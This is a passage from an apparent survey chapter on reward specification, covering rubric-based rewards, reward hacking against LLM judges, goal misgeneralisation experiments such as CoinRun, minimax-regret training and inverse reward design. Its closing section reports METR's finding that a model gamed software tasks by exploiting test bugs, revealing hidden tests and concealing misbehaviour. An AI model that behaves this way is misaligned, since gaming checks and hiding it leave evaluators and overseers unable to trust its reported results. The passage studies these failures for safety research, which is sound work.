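where s_k is the judge's score for criterion k and w_k is its weight. Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: advise emergency care (5 points), name two possible causes (3) and ask how long the pain has lasted (2). An answer that gives only the advice scores 5, and so does one that meets the other two criteria but omits it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify this as a general weakness of adding up points. Their alternative treats the judge's decisions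 as evidence about a single underlying quality and estimates that instead. It raised scores on four sets of prompts by an average of 1.7 points.

Wang and colleagues tried to combine the range of human feedback with the precision of checkable rewards. They used a language model to extract yes-or-no principles, such as whether the code is readable, from written comments on answers. They kept a principle only if everyone who commented on the answer raised a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They then trained a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies a given principle.

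Judging answers against broad principles remains less reliable than checking them against hard rules. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge ranked pairs of answers more accurately when hard rules decided between them than when broader principles did. When principles decided, 19% to 28% of the judge's scores for the worse answers were at least 80 out of 100, depending on how the rubrics were written.

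### Principles that the reward model has never seen

If a reward model could apply any written principle, a person could change the goal without collecting new data. RewardAnything tests this idea. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, trained a model on 150 and kept 50 for testing. The model receives a principle, a prompt and several answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers.

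It ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on the unseen principles, compared with 71.3% for the same language model before this training and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Removing the principles from both training and testing lowered accuracy to 67.4%. Training the model to imitate correct rankings, instead of using reinforcement learning, lowered it to 62.3%, worse than without training. Yu and colleagues suspect that the imitating model memorised its examples.

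The test required interpolation more than extrapolation, because the same people had written all 200 principles in the same five categories. The correct rankings came from a consensus of four language models, including GPT-4.1, and the researchers kept only those that two people both accepted. The training rankings came from the same kind of consensus, without the human check, so the model may partly have learnt to agree with those four judges.

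In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a language model on a different principle, which asked it to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and answer safe requests. They used 2,000 prompts and no human preferences. After training, the model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its refusals of unsafe requests offered something constructive. A one-sentence instruction could therefore be turned into a usable reward, at least for this goal.

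Yu and colleagues also report the best overall score on RM-Bench, an established test of reward models, at 86.4%. Wang and colleagues note that others had already found that this figure uses the wrong kind of average. RewardAnything's scores in the benchmark's four subject areas average 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of the best earlier model in the comparison. The result still supports the use of written principles, because RewardAnything did much better than that model on the hardest pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or better presented than the right one.

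Some reward models write their own principles for each prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that one such model generalised beyond the subjects in its training data. Having the model write the principles saves users even more work, but Wang and colleagues object that users then can't choose them.

### Training against a judge

A reward model's accuracy of 82% is measured on answers that have not been optimised to score well with it. During training, the language model produces more of whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with medical and science questions. They trained the same language model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share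 of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected. The middle column shows how often each judge wrongly credited a criterion before training, according to the panel's majority.

| Judge and subject | Wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% of all criteria | 39%, rising to 65% |
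| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The percentages in the two columns have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. But with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Scores on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while scores with the stronger judge kept rising.

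Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied what it should have stated, and when it discussed the right topic without making the required point. A criterion with two requirements is therefore riskier than two separate criteria.

A better judge can't correct an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong models to compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. These models preferred the trained model's answers when they were given the rubric, but the original model's answers when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a smaller experiment, where performance improved most on criteria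 about style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

Checkable rewards also have weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts models that exploit the exact rules of a checker with models that sway a judge with flattery, self-praise or length. The second kind of exploit is harder to detect because it breaks no explicit rule.

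### Checking the translation before training

A person can test a reward on a few examples before any agent trains on it. Suppose the target in the package task is three metres away, and a language model writes a reward that gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 5 for arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. The person describes a push that takes 60 steps, a gentler one that takes 80, and a throw that takes 10, then calculates the return of each.

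| Reward | 60-step push | 80-step push | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 4.98 | 4.29 | 7.36 |
| Progress counts only with both hands on the package | 4.98 | 4.29 | 4.52 |
| Arrival also requires both hands | 4.98 | 4.29 | 0 |

The first version clearly favours the throw. The second seems to correct this if the person tries only the faster push, but the throw still beats the gentler push. Adding up the whole return matters because, as Booth and colleagues found, people tend to judge rewards one state at a time.

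The equivalent check for a rubric is to review the judge's decisions on a sample of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with five candidate judges and 2,000 prompts. One judge agreed with the panel on only 62% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited 37%, so a developer could have ruled it out before training. The person can also compare the rubric's ranking of some answers with their own overall preference. If the two disagree, the rubric probably omits something. Wang and colleagues had three volunteers check whether the extracted principles matched the original comments, and the majority agreed that 88.9% of the principles did.

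These checks cover only behaviour that the person thought to include or that the untrained model already produces. Optimisation can produce other behaviour, as it did with GPT-4o-mini, so the checks need repeating during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family score new answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's do not, the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without giving better answers.

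## When does an agent competently pursue the wrong goal?

Even if the reward was checked before training and was correct throughout, the agent may learn a different goal that earned the same rewards. Nobody will notice until the two goals require different behaviour.

### Three ways to fail at a new task

Suppose a visible lamp marks the goal in the corridor and always stands in cell 5 during training. "Go to the lamp" and "go right" produce the same movements and the same return of 0.81 from cell 3, so nothing in training favours one over the other. When someone moves the lamp to cell 1, the agent may still walk right and earn nothing, although it can see the lamp and walk left. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and the table compares it with two others.

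| Failure | Example | Skills | Return on the stated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | The agent gets stuck in a longer corridor | Lost | Low |
| Misspecified goal | The agent paces back and forth to collect a bonus for progress | Intact | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The lamp moves left and the agent walks right | Intact | Low |

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the return to distinguish exploiting a badly written reward from learning the wrong goal. The agent gets a high return in the first case and a low return in the second, even though the reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen to the same agent.

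Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from no goal at all by comparing how well two explanations fit the agent's path. One is that the agent was trying to reach some goal, and the other is that it was following a rule without one. In a small grid, they gave the goal explanation a probability above 99.9% for a path to the goal's old position, and 7% for a policy that got stuck after starting somewhere new. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little more training or a different prompt would get it to do the task.

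The distinction between capability failures and pursuing the wrong goal affects which remedy to choose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a world model and a learned reward model. A better world model would reduce its capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

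### What moving the coin revealed

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learnt to reach it reliably in levels with many different layouts.

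The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Training on varied layouts had taught it to cope with new obstacles, but not to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. The coin therefore had little or no influence on where these agents went.

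A further test showed that "go to the end" was also too simple a description. The learning algorithm had trained one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. The two networks had therefore learnt different substitutes for the coin, so correcting the critic's estimates might not have corrected the agent's behaviour.

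Placing coins randomly in 2% of the training levels improved the results greatly, and doing so in more levels improved them further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learnt to collect coins elsewhere.

### Colours, keys and misleading partners

The next table summarises other experiments by the two groups. In each, the rewards in training were correct.

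| Task | In training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Find a yellow line in a maze | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
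| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters |
| Visit spheres in the right order | A partner that knew the order | A partner that used a wrong order | Followed the partner |

The maze with the gem has no correct answer unless the designer says whether colour or shape matters. The agent followed colour 89% of the time. The training rewards fitted both goals, so this preference came from the network and learning algorithm.

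Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests, but it gave the agent something to aim for more often. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise or more frequent than the intended goal. The trade-off between goals that are easy to state and goals that are easy to learn can therefore take another form, in which a person states a sparse goal correctly but the agent learns a denser one.

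The agent that followed its partner did much worse than a random agent because it was penalised for each wrong sphere it visited. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which would usually earn a reward close to zero.

They also tested a language model, Gopher, on arithmetic. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known, and ten examples, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering, despite the instruction.

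A second case is harder to classify. InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learnt to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. If so, the training signal was wrong and the model learnt what that signal rewarded. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so these don't show how common it is.

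### Why telling the agent its goal may not help

A goal-conditioned policy learns to use its goal input only if training favours doing so. Suppose the corridor agent is told "left" or "right", and during training the lamp is always at the end named in the instruction. Following the instruction and following the lamp then earn the same return. If the person later says "left" while the lamp is on the right, the agent could follow either one.

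The same applies to robots that ignore instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested a robot policy in two sets of simulated tasks. In the first, ten goals shared a single scene, so only the instruction identified the task, and the policy completed the instructed task 97% of the time. In the second, each task had its own arrangement of objects. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the scene, the policy ignored the change. The paper links this failure to what the scene revealed about the task, since the same kind of policy followed instructions when it had no other clue.

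Other results are less clear. *InstructMove* (2026) gave π0.5, a robot model, different instructions in 100 fixed scenes. A valid description of a new object could redirect the robot, but it often grasped something even when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where some goals could be specified and others could not. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers suggest that subtle features of the scene determined which goal they pursued.

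An agent can also follow an instruction too rigidly by associating it with a place instead of an object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests robots for this by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closes. If the robot goes to the object's old place, it is using the instruction but not looking for the object.

Most of this evidence comes from robots that learnt by imitation. Agents trained with hindsight relabelling to reach target states may be less vulnerable, because the algorithm pairs the same recorded state with several goals, which makes it harder to predict the goal from the scene. None of these experiments compares the two.

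### Varying what usually stays the same

The simplest remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and its substitutes require different actions. This worked in CoinRun and in the monster game, where agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered enough situations without monsters to behave almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. For goals given as instructions, the equivalent is to change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, as *CAST* did. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) extends this to instructions that combine skills in a way nobody has demonstrated, although the demonstrations do include the skill the robot needs at that moment.

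The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner of the maze, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The designer also has to guess which features matter, because nobody can vary everything that would otherwise stay constant in training. An accidental regularity is easy to miss because the agent performs well as long as the regularity holds.

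### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to find the informative situations automatically using regret, the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent's policy gets. In the table, the lamp is on the right in 99% of training levels and on the left in 1%.

| Policy | Return, lamp on right | Return, lamp on left | Average in training | Largest regret |
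|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the lamp | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The averages differ by only 0.008, so an algorithm that gets within 0.01 of the best average could settle on either policy. The policies differ clearly in their largest regret. An adversary that picks the level with the highest regret will keep moving the lamp to the left until the agent learns to follow it.

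Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of levels distinguish the two goals, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal meets that condition. But if the agent's largest regret across levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, and the agent can observe which level it is in, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. The first result shows that ordinary training can go wrong, but not how often it does.

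In practice, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate new levels and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret.
3. Train the agent on those levels and update the estimates.
4. In the more advanced version, make small changes to these levels and keep the results if their regret is high.

Choosing levels by regret differs from choosing them by success rate. An agent that always walks right never reaches a lamp on the left, so Florensa and colleagues' rule of practising on goals of intermediate difficulty would discard that level as too hard, even though it is the most useful one.

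Experiments with the approach used three grid-worlds: a maze with cheese usually in a corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests. When training levels were drawn at random, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods prevented this at 1%. The most advanced method, when given the exact regret, prevented it in every environment even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

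Calculating exact regret requires solving each level, which is rarely possible outside such small environments. A substitute is to subtract the agent's current return from the best return it has achieved on that level. If the agent has never done well there, both returns are low, so the estimate is small even if the true regret is large. This happened with the keys and chests, where the advanced method did worse than training on random levels when it relied on estimates.

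The adversary must also be able to create or find levels that separate the goals. When no training level did so, the advanced method still succeeded if its small changes could produce one that did. The reward must also be correct in these rare situations, where a designer is least likely to have checked it.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address rewards that fail in situations the designer never considered. Their agent treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that

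chance of stating reward R̃ when the true reward is R ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that R̃ produces in training),

where "true return" is the return according to R, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then works backwards with Bayes' rule to find which true rewards are plausible. If two rewards would have led to equally good behaviour in the training environment, the stated reward can't distinguish them.

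Suppose a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target and −0.1 for each step. The robot later meets lava. The reward has no term for lava, but the designer could value crossing it at −1, 0 or 1 without contradicting anything in training. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps.

| Route | Lava worth −1 | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Average | Worst case |
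|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Detour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot that averages over the possibilities takes the short route, as it would if it followed the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

They tested this in a simulated landscape where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. Their cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted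 sum of the raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings, and the cautious robot went to the target on which both still agreed. A CoinRun agent that reasoned this way would look for a coin at the end of the level, but it might not know what to do if the coin were somewhere else.

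A drawback of the robot's caution is that it would go round the unknown terrain even if that terrain were gold, because the numbers in the table would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Their method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and has to solve a planning problem while it infers the reward, which limits it to small environments.

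Inverse reward design protects mainly against misspecified goals, and its robot plans with explicit rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest a similar approach for learned policies: keep several that fit the training data and ask a person when they disagree. But if the agent has to wait until all of them agree, it may rarely act. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes related methods that train a collection of models and then choose the most suitable one. One model might go to the coin and another to the end of the level, and a single test level would be enough to tell them apart.

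### Cheating by a language-model agent

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests include more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

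In some attempts the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

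| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

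The cheating most resembles exploiting a misspecified goal, because the model earned credit from an automatic test without doing the work. But the instructions also described the goal, and some of the model's strategies broke the task's rules, so it was not pursuing the goal as described. METR also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, so it is less likely to have simply misunderstood the instructions.

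Whether this is also goal misgeneralisation depends on how OpenAI trained the model, which METR's post does not describe. If training rewarded the model for exploiting similar loopholes in its tests, the training reward was misspecified. If training rewarded only genuine solutions, passing the tests and solving the task may have coincided in training, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did, but differed in METR's tasks. Both explanations could be partly true.

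Capability failure may also be involved, since the model may have cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve. METR thinks the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Running the same tasks with the loopholes closed would show how many the model can solve honestly, but finding out why it cheated would also require records of what its training rewarded.
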